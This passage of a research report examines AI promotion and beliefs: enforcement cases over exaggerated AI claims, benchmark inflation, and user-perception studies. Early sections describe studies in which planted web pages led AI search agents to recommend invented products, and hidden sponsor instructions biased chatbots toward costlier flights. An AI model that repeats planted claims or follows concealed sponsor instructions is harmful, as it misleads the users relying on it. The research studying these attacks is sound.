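Luo and Chen's results suggest which AI tools are most at risk, although their study did not test any. The models recommended invented brands least often when the real ones were already familiar to them. On average they recommended an invented phone or computer 23% of the time and an invented restaurant 82% of the time. A question about the best general chatbot is probably closer to the phone case, because the main companies are familiar to the models. A question about add-ons for a new coding agent may be closer to the restaurant case, since most of the names are newer than the models' training data.

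*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences among 13 models. The share of planted claims that ended up as recommendations ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31% for Gemini 3 Flash. Several planted pages worked better than one if they seemed to come from different sources, but not if they repeated the same source. The models therefore made much the same mistake as the readers who counted several articles with one origin as separate evidence.

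Chen and colleagues also ran a small test with add-ons for AI agents, the closest any of these experiments came to AI tools. Two OpenAI models accepted nearly all of the invented add-ons, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually rejected a real agent program even when nobody had tampered with the search results. AI companies have released newer models since both studies, so the rankings may have changed.

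Both teams assumed that the planted pages would appear in the search results, which is the hard part for a marketer. There is less evidence from the open web. In October 2026, Island described 88 GitHub projects with faked stars and development histories. When its researchers asked ChatGPT for the best tools to connect to the shopping platform Shopify, one of the 88 was among the top suggestions, and Google's AI summary included it too (Neely, 2026, *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)*). Island showed that the project's history was fake and that the assistants recommended it, but could not say whether they recommended it because of that history.

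None of these studies tested whether assistants keep disclosure labels when they summarise a page, since the planted pages looked like sincere reviews or reports and had no labels. A sponsored article about an AI tool might carry a "paid partnership" label in its header, and an assistant summarising it could easily repeat the praise and leave out the payment. How often this happens is unknown. Creators leave most paid posts unlabelled, so the assistant will often have no label to pass on.

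### Labelled advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI also sells advertising in ChatGPT openly. In January 2026 it announced a test of ads below answers for Americans on the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan (Fortune, 2026). In May it let businesses buy the ads directly, with a goal of $2.5 billion in ad revenue for the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). By the end of August, ad sales had reached a rate of $1 billion a year and tens of thousands of advertisers were using the system, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

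Unlike planted pages, these ads appear in a separate, labeled box, and the reader can see who is advertising. OpenAI's *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026) also states that ads do not change ChatGPT's answers. The best outside evidence comes from *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads*, in which the marketing agency Seer Interactive looked at 3,697 of the ads and found that the advertiser appeared in the answer above its ad only 5.4% of the time. That fits OpenAI's statement but doesn't prove it, because nobody has published how often the same companies appear in answers to the same questions when they aren't advertising.

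OpenAI has changed the label on its ads from "Sponsored" to "Ad" and moved it from the top left of the box to the right-hand side, according to Search Engine Roundtable. The new word may be clearer, since labels that used the word "advertising" did better in the experiments that Eisend and colleagues combined, but fewer people may notice it in its new position. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* treats OpenAI's design as one of the more obvious ways to show ads, and warns that some companies could move towards putting paid links among an answer's cited sources.

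A business that runs a chatbot can also bias its answers with hidden instructions that favour a sponsor. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested this with flights in *Just Ask for a Table*. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the alternative, but given a mild hint about sponsorship, ten openly available models recommended it 46.9% of the time and two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% and zero respectively. Asking for a table would probably help less against planted pages, because the assistant would use them to fill it in.

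## Advertised reliability compared with measured reliability

Some sellers of AI products advertise a success rate, which buyers can test, unlike a star count. Regulators, prosecutors and researchers have compared advertised rates with measured ones for a few products, and the gaps have ranged from almost nothing to nearly 100 percentage points.

The American cases below come from the FTC, federal prosecutors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors.

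| Product | Advertised | Found or alleged | Gap | Date of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workado's detector of AI-written text | 98.3% accurate | At best 74.5% accurate on non-academic text | 24 points | 2025 |
| Presto Voice, which takes drive-through orders | Over 95% of orders with no intervention | In the first version of its own system, people entered every order | At least 95 points | 2025 |
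| Nate's shopping app | Full automation except in "edge cases" | About 0% automated | Nearly 100 points | Charges in 2025 |
| DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" | A substitute for a human lawyer | The company ran no test | Unknown | 2024–25 |
| Air AI's conversational software | Replaces customer service staff | The FTC announced no accuracy test | Unknown | 2025–26 |
| Cox Media Group's "Active Listening" | Aims ads using overheard conversations | Used no voice data | The feature did not exist | 2026 |

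### A real score from the wrong test

According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado's 98.3% figure came from students in Norway who had built a detector for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it to distinguish research abstracts written by people from those written by ChatGPT, and it did very well on academic text.

Workado put the students' detector on its website, promoted it for marketing copy, and for about a year sold unlimited use for $49 a month. It falsely told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia. Workado never tested the detector on the kind of writing its customers submitted. The students had tested it on non-academic text and posted those results too. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the detector identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

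When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave the accuracy on general-purpose content as 53% and said the product "did no better than a coin toss." That is too harsh. In the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the 53% applies only to text that an AI wrote. A coin would also flag half of all human writing, and the detector almost certainly did not. If the students tested equal numbers of human and AI texts, and both figures come from the same test, the detector correctly cleared about 96% of the human ones:

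(53.2% + 95.8%) / 2 = 74.5%

If a publisher received 100 articles, ten of them written by AI, a detector with the advertised accuracy would flag about ten of the AI articles and one or two of the human ones, so about 87% of its flags would be correct. At the measured accuracy, it would flag about five of the AI articles and four of the human ones. Only 58% of its flags would be correct, and a publisher who acted on them would wrongly accuse about four writers.

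The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order requires Workado to describe its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim, but does not require it to pay anything. The disclosure is more useful to a buyer than a fine, because the words "tested on research abstracts" would have warned most of Workado's customers.

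### People doing the work of the AI

Presto told investors that its drive-through system had "non-intervention" rates above 95%. This was accurate in a narrow sense. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the rate counted orders that the restaurant's own staff did not have to touch, while workers in the Philippines and India handled them instead. In the first version of Presto's own system, which restaurants began using in September 2022, software transcribed the customer's speech, a worker abroad read the text and entered the order, and software read the confirmation back. A later version, tested from June 2023, could complete some orders alone, but people still entered about 70% of all orders.

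A restaurant owner who is short of staff might reasonably care about the rate Presto reported, but an investor would want to know how much of the work people were doing, because a company that needs a worker for every order has to keep hiring as it grows. One Presto executive complained in January 2023 that the company was quoting 95% to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work." Presto settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Restaurant Dive reported that Presto later announced a version it said worked without remote agents, but there seems to be no independent test of that claim.

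Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, faces more serious charges. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed the app's purchases, while hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre typed in the orders. Prosecutors put the true automation rate at "effectively zero percent" and allege that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, calling the data a trade secret. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (2025).

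Trying Nate's service would not have shown customers that its advertising was exaggerated, although trying a product is normally a good way to find that out. A customer who pressed "buy" and received her sneakers had seen the service succeed, and she could not tell whether software or a person had filled in the form.

A system with hidden human help can still work. In May 2018 Google played recordings of its Duplex program phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. Axios questioned whether the calls were genuine, partly because the staff who answered never named their businesses. The next month Google let reporters take live calls from the program, and it performed much as it had in the recordings. In 2019 Google told *The New York Times* that a person started about 25% of Duplex calls and stepped in on about 15% of the others. Duplex therefore wasn't fake, but it wasn't fully automated either,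 since it handled only about 64% of calls by itself.

### Claims that nobody tested

DoNotPay called its subscription service "the world's first robot lawyer." The FTC charged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to assess the documents and advice it produced. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and may not claim to perform like a real lawyer without evidence. The FTC did not find that the service was worse than a human lawyer by any particular amount, and some of its advice may have been good.

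The FTC's case against Air AI was mostly about money. The agency alleged that the company had promised buyers large earnings from software that could replace human customer service representatives, and that some small businesses lost as much as $250,000. National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026) dates the settlement to 24 March 2026. It includes an $18 million judgment, but according to the FTC, the operators can't afford that and will pay $50,000.

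Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold local businesses an advertising service called Active Listening. They claimed that an algorithm picked up relevant conversations from people's phones and other devices, then aimed advertisements at the speakers. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The firms agreed in May 2026 to pay a combined $930,000. Bloomberg Law reported in *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026) that the agency believed the service would have been illegal even if it had worked. The FTC (2026) made the orders final on 27 August.

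Exaggerated claims about AI can frighten people as well as impress them. A shop owner who believed the Active Listening pitch overestimated what she was buying, and a member of the public who heard about it could easily have concluded that AI was already monitoring her kitchen.

The FTC has withdrawn one AI order, against the writing tool Rytr. The withdrawal, on 22 December 2025, was the agency's first action under a White House plan that tells it to review all its past orders for burdens on AI innovation, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The original complaint was that customers could use Rytr to write fake reviews, and it did not concern how well the tool worked. The FTC said it would keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and it reached the Air AI and Cox settlements afterward.

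### Two famous demonstrations

Regulators' cases mostly involve a specific statement or number. A video is harder to check because it rarely contains an explicit claim. On 6 December 2023, Google published "Hands-on with Gemini", in which its new model appeared to watch a person's hands and talk with him as he drew a duck and played games. Google disclosed in the video's description that it had shortened the answers and reduced the delay.

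Google's Gemini demonstration video did not mention that the conversation it showed had never taken place in that form. The day after the video's release, Google told Bloomberg that it had used still frames from the footage and typed its prompts. In the video, a man makes three hand gestures and Gemini identifies the game as rock, paper, scissors. In an accompanying blog post that gave some of the prompts, Google showed Gemini three photographs with a question that included the words "Hint: it's a game." Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, replied to critics that the prompts and outputs were real, and that Google had made the video to inspire developers.

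According to Vinyals, the model really could work out the game in the video from a few pictures and a hint. Viewers who thought it was following live video and speech were wrong about the conditions, and assuming that the clips were cherry-picked would not have corrected that mistake. Google began releasing an assistant that could discuss what a phone's camera was showing in spring 2025, so a business that planned around the advertised product when the video came out in December 2023 would have waited about 16 months for it.

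In March 2024 the startup Cognition introduced Devin as "the first AI software engineer." One launch video showed Devin working on a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, reviewed the footage and found that Devin had not delivered what the client asked for. Some of the errors Devin fixed in the video were in code it had written itself. Brown did the job in about half an hour, while timestamps in the video suggested Devin had taken many hours.

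Cognition had also reported that Devin solved 13.86% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source software, but this figure attracted less attention. It was far above the previous best, though Devin still failed on about six in seven problems. In January 2025, three researchers at the company Answer.AI reported on a month of using Devin for their own work. It had succeeded at 3 of 20 tasks and failed at 14, with 3 unclear. That is a 15% success rate, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

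The tasks were different, so the close match with 13.86% is partly luck. Even so, reading Cognition's technical report would have given someone a much better idea of what Devin could do than watching the video.

Devin and its rivals then improved quickly. In November 2025 Cognition reported that customers accepted 67% of Devin's proposed code changes, up from 34% a year earlier. Customers choose which jobs to give Devin, so this is not a success rate on a fixed set of tasks. SWE-bench comes closer to measuring that, and in the same month Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 81% of the problems in a checked subset of the benchmark. A viewer who overestimated coding agents in early 2024 and never revised her opinion might well have been underestimating them by the end of 2025.

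### When the seller pays for the study

A controlled experiment should be better evidence than a video, even if the seller pays for it. The best-known experiment on AI coding tools is Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues' *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). Three of its four authors worked at Microsoft or GitHub, which sell the coding assistant Copilot. The researchers recruited 95 professional programmers, gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot, and asked everyone to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. The Copilot group took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took. The margin of error was wide, from 21% to 89%. GitHub later advertised that developers could code "up to 55% faster."

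In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. They found that developers with access to an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks, but the estimate was imprecise, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

The two results are on different scales. Finishing 26% more tasks in the same time means spending about 21% less time on each, because 1/1.26 is 0.79. So the fair comparison is between a 56% time saving on the web server and one of about 21% at work. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) also found a time saving of about 21% when 96 Google engineers attempted a more realistic task, though again with a wide margin of error.

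It would be easy to blame Microsoft's money for the difference, but Microsoft researchers also worked on the larger study, and two people were authors of both. The choice of task can explain it without any bias in the measurements. Writing a small program from nothing, with a clear specification and tests to pass, suits a coding assistant very well. Developers also spend time in meetings, reading old code and waiting for reviews, where Copilot as it was then could do little. If *f* is the share of working time that resembles the web server task, and the tool saves 55.8% of that time and nothing elsewhere, the total saving is:

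0.558 × *f*

*f* has to be about 0.37 for the total saving to be 21%, so a developer who spends 37% of her week on such work would get both results from the same tool. If *f* were 0.10, the saving would be under 6%. The tool may even slow some work down, as the evaluation group METR found in its trial with experienced developers.

The company could advertise a 55% saving instead of 21% without falsifying anything. It only had to choose a task that suited its product and leave the task's name out of the advertisement, much as Workado left out the word "academic".

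### What sponsorship does to results in medicine

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) measured this kind of effect across medical research. Their Cochrane review, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, combined 75 papers that had compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

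The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the treatment), so sloppy methods don't seem to be the reason. That leaves choices the usual checks barely cover, such as which rival treatment to test against, at what dose, and whether to publish. Companies may also be good at picking effective products to study, in which case part of the 1.27 is not bias.

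Direct comparisons between rival drugs show how much those choices can matter. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of them. Since the three drugs in the title can't all be better than one another, some of those trials must have been misleading.

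There seems to be no comparable review of AI research, so the figure of 1.27 may not apply to AI. Drug companies generally have to register their trials before they start, which makes bad results harder to hide, while an AI company can run a benchmark fifty times in an afternoon without telling anyone. That suggests a larger effect in AI. But outsiders can often repeat an AI test for a few hundred dollars, while repeating a drug trial costs millions, so errors in AI results should be found sooner.

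A researcher could measure the effect by collecting several hundred published comparisons of AI models and recording who funded each comparison, which model won, and whether the funder had chosen the tasks. The researcher could then calculate how much more often a model wins when its maker funds the comparison.

### A benchmark with an undisclosed funder

A different worry arose from OpenAI's connection to FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of them, compared with under 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch revised its paper to say that OpenAI had supported the project, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

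Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in January 2025 and explained that the contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI until around o3's launch. OpenAI could see a large share of the problems and their solutions, though it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch was keeping back a separate set that OpenAI had not seen.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems. But readers in December could not weigh that possibility, because they did not know that the company being tested had paid for the test and had access to many of the answers.

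When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The test had nearly 300 problems, so chance accounts for only about 2 points either way. Epoch suggested that OpenAI had used more computing power, a better set-up for the model or a different selection of problems. The public o3 was also a different model from the December one. OpenAI had said at the announcement that the 25% came from "aggressive" computing settings, so the claim could have been accurate for a system that customers could never use.

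Customers waited another four months for a model that performed at the advertised level. In August 2025 Epoch measured GPT-5 at about 25% on the same benchmark, and by December OpenAI was reporting 40% for GPT-5.2.

Another disputed OpenAI result gained support much sooner. In July 2025 the company announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Mathematicians objected that OpenAI had arranged its own marking instead of using the competition's. But OpenAI published the model's proofs, so anyone with the training could check them. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Google DeepMind reported that the official markers had given its own model the same score, which made OpenAI's result much easier to believe.

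### Reporting the best of many scores

Companies can also inflate a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The score is inflated even if each test is run honestly and all the versions are equally good.

Every test result contains some luck. A model that answers 70% of all possible questions correctly will not get exactly 140 right out of a random 200. Its score has a standard deviation, σ, of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 points. If a company tests *n* equally good versions, each on its own random questions, the best score will on average be:

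70% + σ × *m*(*n*)

Here *m*(*n*) is the average size of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows quickly at first and then slowly.

| Versions tested | *m*(*n*) | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.8% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 73.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 75.0% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 76.5% |

A buyer of the best-scoring of 27 versions would see an advertised reliability of 76.5% but get a product with a reliability of 70%. The inflation is smaller if all the versions answer the same 200 questions, because an easy set of questions raises every version's score alike.

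Some versions really are better than others. If their true success rates vary as much as their scores vary by chance, the best-scoring of 27 versions will score about 79% on average and have a true rate of about 75%, so half of the apparent gain is real. Retesting that version on fresh questions removes the other half and costs very little compared with training a model.

LMArena ranks chatbots by having people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model, which ended up 17 points apart. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which sells models that compete in the same ranking, so they had an interest in the result.

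LMArena's operators replied that every company was free to submit as many versions as it liked, and they disputed several of the paper's figures. Their reply addresses the charge of favouritism better than the statistical problem, because letting every company pick its best score still favours those that can afford to build more versions.

The effect of luck depends on the number of votes. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, an LMArena score has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so picking the best of 27 equal versions would add about 13 points. That could move a model up a few places in a crowded ranking, but the gain would fade after release if the site kept collecting new votes and based the score on those.

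In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on LMArena's ranking for Llama 4 Maverick, saying in its announcement that the score belonged to an experimental chat version. A spokesperson described that version as one of several variants the company had tried. When LMArena added the version that people could download, it came about 32nd, a drop much too large for a 13-point gain from luck to explain. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and tightened the rules.

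### Why exposed cases can't give a rate

Cases like these don't show that most AI advertising is false. They became public because a customer complained, an investigator had time, or a sceptical programmer made a video. If 1,000 AI products advertised a success rate and an agency had enough lawyers to bring five cases a year, it would bring five whether 50 or 500 of the claims were false. The number of cases therefore gives no evidence for one possibility over the other.

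The selection can also leave out accurate claims. Few people investigate a product whose advertised accuracy turns out to be right, and few journalists would write about it. Google's Duplex and OpenAI's Olympiad result are on record as accurate mainly because people had doubted them.

The enforcement cases are also weak evidence about the largest AI laboratories, because none of the six companies develops leading models and several allegedly sold something that barely existed. Google, OpenAI and Meta had working systems, and the disputes were about the conditions under which a video was made or a score obtained. Those conditions still matter to a buyer, but people usually correct false beliefs about them sooner because millions can use the product.

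A random audit could estimate how often AI products' advertised success rates are seriously exaggerated, but nobody seems to have done one. Researchers would list every AI product that advertises a measurable success rate, draw 200 at random, and test each on its typical customer's work. If 30 of them fell more than 10 points short of their advertised rates, the rate of serious exaggeration would be about 15%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The researchers would have to decide beforehand which measurement counts, since Workado's detector fell short by 24 points on overall accuracy and by 45 on catching AI-written text.

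## What users and developers believe about AI, and how far promotion explains it

To work out how far promotion has distorted beliefs about AI, researchers need to know how wrong people are and how wrong they would still be if no company had paid for a favourable message. Studies have measured several kinds of error, mostly overestimates, but researchers know much less about what causes them.

### Beliefs that researchers could check

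Pollsters can tell that a belief is wrong only if they know the right answer. YouGov asked a question with a known answer in April 2026 and found that 34% of Americans, and 41% of those who used AI daily, knew that "LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. But that question tested vocabulary, so the result doesn't show whether people know how often ChatGPT is right.

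In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to read a chatbot's explanation of its answer to a question and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. Most participants probably couldn't have answered the multiple-choice questions alone, so they had to judge by the explanation. They overestimated the chatbots' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. They overestimated accuracy less when the explanation's wording matched the probability that the model assigned to its answer, expressing doubt when that probability was low.

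The size of such an error depends on the questions asked. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, including many that the models were likely to get wrong. The three models answered between 50% and 63% correctly. A participant who expected a chatbot to do as well as it does on everyday questions would have looked overconfident in this test.

The models were also much weaker than today's. A user who gives every answer a 75% chance of being right overestimates a model with 55% accuracy by 20 points, but underestimates one with 90% accuracy by 15. If people's confidence has changed more slowly than the models' accuracy, some of the old overestimates may have become underestimates.

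People also misjudge how much time AI saves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants on small tasks such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medalist. In one study, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them alone or with a chatbot.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
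| Time with a chatbot | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

Participants' predictions for working alone were about right, so nearly all of the error was in their predictions for working with the chatbot. They seem to have forgotten the work of using it. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, and dealing with the reply took another 38. On the easier versions of the jobs, people with a chatbot were 10 seconds slower than people without one. A person could finish any of these jobs alone in under five minutes, so the result is weak evidence about longer jobs, such as a report that would take a week.

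A third kind of error is that users overestimate their own results. WBUR (2026) describes a study in which people answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admissions test. Those who used AI scored three points higher on average than those who didn't, but overestimated their own scores by four. People also overrate their test scores without AI, so only part of the four points may reflect a mistake about the tool.

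### Trust and worry are different questions

Most national polls ask how people feel about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July, 18% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years and 39% expected a negative one. Researchers can't yet check whether either group is right.

People can be pessimistic about AI's effects and still think highly of its abilities. In the same survey, 58% expected AI to be bad for employment, and people who fear losing their jobs to AI presumably think it can do those jobs. In the spring, only 17% expected AI to be good for the country, but 57% expected it to be good for medical research.

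Behaviour is also hard to interpret. According to the Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. That could be sensible or reckless, depending on whether the answer was a film recommendation or a drug dose.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asks developers similar questions in a yearly survey. In the 2025 edition, which drew 49,009 responses, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, and 47% used them daily, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). But the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% to 33%, The Decoder reported, and the share with a favourable view of AI tools fell to 60%, after two years above 70%. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but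 reluctant to use AI* (2025) presents the combination of rising use and falling trust as the survey's main news.

According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), developers choose whether to take part, and the 2025 survey replaced a yes-or-no question about use with one about frequency. A ten-point drop in trust could partly reflect who answered, but it could also reflect better knowledge of the tools. A developer who has to throw away half of what a tool writes is right not to trust its accuracy, but may still be right to use it if the other half saves enough time.

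### Sixteen developers who felt faster

The clearest case of skilled people misjudging AI comes from a METR trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. They had an average of five years' experience on their own project, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

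Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, then forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported their working time. They completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed.

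The last column below applies each percentage to a task that would take two hours without AI.

| | Effect of AI on working time | Time for the two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 73 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 91 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less | 96 minutes |
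| Measured | 19% more | 143 minutes |

The developers thought AI had saved them about 24 minutes on such a task, but it had added about 23. The measured effect is uncertain because only 16 developers took part, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. Even at the low end, the developers' estimate was 22 percentage points too favourable.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, and their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But each developer did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they could not compare the two times for the same task. The recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the output and sitting idle. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have remembered easier work as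 taking less time, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence either way.

The slowdown applies to a narrow setting. The researchers found signs that three things contributed to it: the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects, and the unreliability of the AI tools, whose suggestions developers accepted less than 44% of the time. A beginner writing a small new program might well have saved time. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, found the result plausible for the models and tasks of early 2025 but worried that people would misread it as a finding about AI in general.

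METR did not vary what the developers had seen about AI or measure the effect of any advertising on them, so the trial did not test promotion. Promotion could have raised the developers' initial forecasts, but it is a weaker explanation for the estimate they made after many hours of using the tools on their own work. The outside experts had less direct experience. Their forecasts of 38% and 39% fall between the 21% saving in an earlier experiment by researchers at Google and the 56% saving in one by researchers at Microsoft and GitHub. This is consistent with the experts having relied on research by companies that sell coding tools, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

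### Why the follow-up is hard to read

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to save time. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, puts METR's overall estimate at about 6% and finds savings of 5% to 25%, depending on context.

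METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and refusing was easier after the pay was cut to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

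Leaving tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time on four and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%. If she keeps three of the four suitable tasks out of the trial, the saving on the remaining seven is only about 7%.

Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often started an unrelated job while an agent worked. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour, it isn't obvious how much of that hour belongs to each task.

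Coding models have improved a great deal since both trials, and the best now often finish software jobs by themselves that would take a skilled person a day or more. The 19% slowdown therefore probably underestimates current AI coding tools. The first trial's gap between felt and measured speed is more likely to last, because developers using a better model still can't see how long the job would have taken without it. For the same reason, the very large speedups that some developers now report aren't strong evidence, though some may be real.

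### When only the description changes

Experiments that change what people hear about an AI system, but not the system itself, come closer to testing the effect of promotion. They resemble drug trials in which some patients unknowingly take a sugar pill.

The study most like marketing is *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), in which 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse that had no AI. The researchers presented it once as a plain mouse, once as a mouse with AI that corrected jerky movements, and once as a mouse with AI that adapted to the user's heart rate and sweat. On a scale from 1 (worse) to 7 (better), students rated their expected performance 3.6 with the plain mouse and about 5.6 with either "AI" mouse.

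The two-point jump is impressive, but an advertisement would probably have a smaller effect. Students had to compare each mouse with the others, so anyone who expected more from the AI versions had to expect less from the plain one. The students also heard the claims from a researcher in a laboratory, who would normally have less reason than an advertiser to mislead them.

The students' speed and accuracy were nearly identical under all three descriptions, and the workload and usability ratings they gave after each round did not differ reliably. Yet in interviews many described the first "AI" mouse as smoother or faster, and even after about 700 clicks, none suspected that the AI was imaginary.

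An earlier pair of experiments found that people's ratings can also stay inflated after they use a system. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people scrambled words to solve and told some of them that AI would adjust the difficulty to suit them, though again there was no AI. The first experiment, with 255 people in the analysis, compared two invented systems against no help. People who were told that the system would respond to their errors expected to do better, and afterwards they thought that they had. A more elaborate story, about AI reading people's stress through a webcam, had no statistically significant effect.

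In the second experiment, 75 people attempted puzzles both with the webcam story and with no help. This time the story worked, and people still rated their performance with the "AI" as better after finishing. On average, they solved about 61% of the puzzles either way.

In the second experiment, participants predicted their score with the supposed AI almost exactly but underestimated how well they would do alone. Before each set of 40 puzzles, they expected to solve 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without it, and they actually solved about 24.5 and 24.3. Yu and colleagues found something similar for mental effort. Participants correctly judged how little effort a task took with a chatbot but overestimated the effort of doing it themselves. An advertiser could exploit this by making the unaided task look hard, without exaggerating anything about the product.

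Descriptions of a chatbot can also affect longer conversations with it. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 310 people talked to a mental-health chatbot for about half an hour. Beforehand, the researchers told a third of them that the chatbot cared about them, a third that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to manipulate them. In the first group, 88% believed what they were told, compared with 79% in the second and 44% in the third (Zewe, *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*). Those who expected a caring chatbot also rated its advice as more effective.

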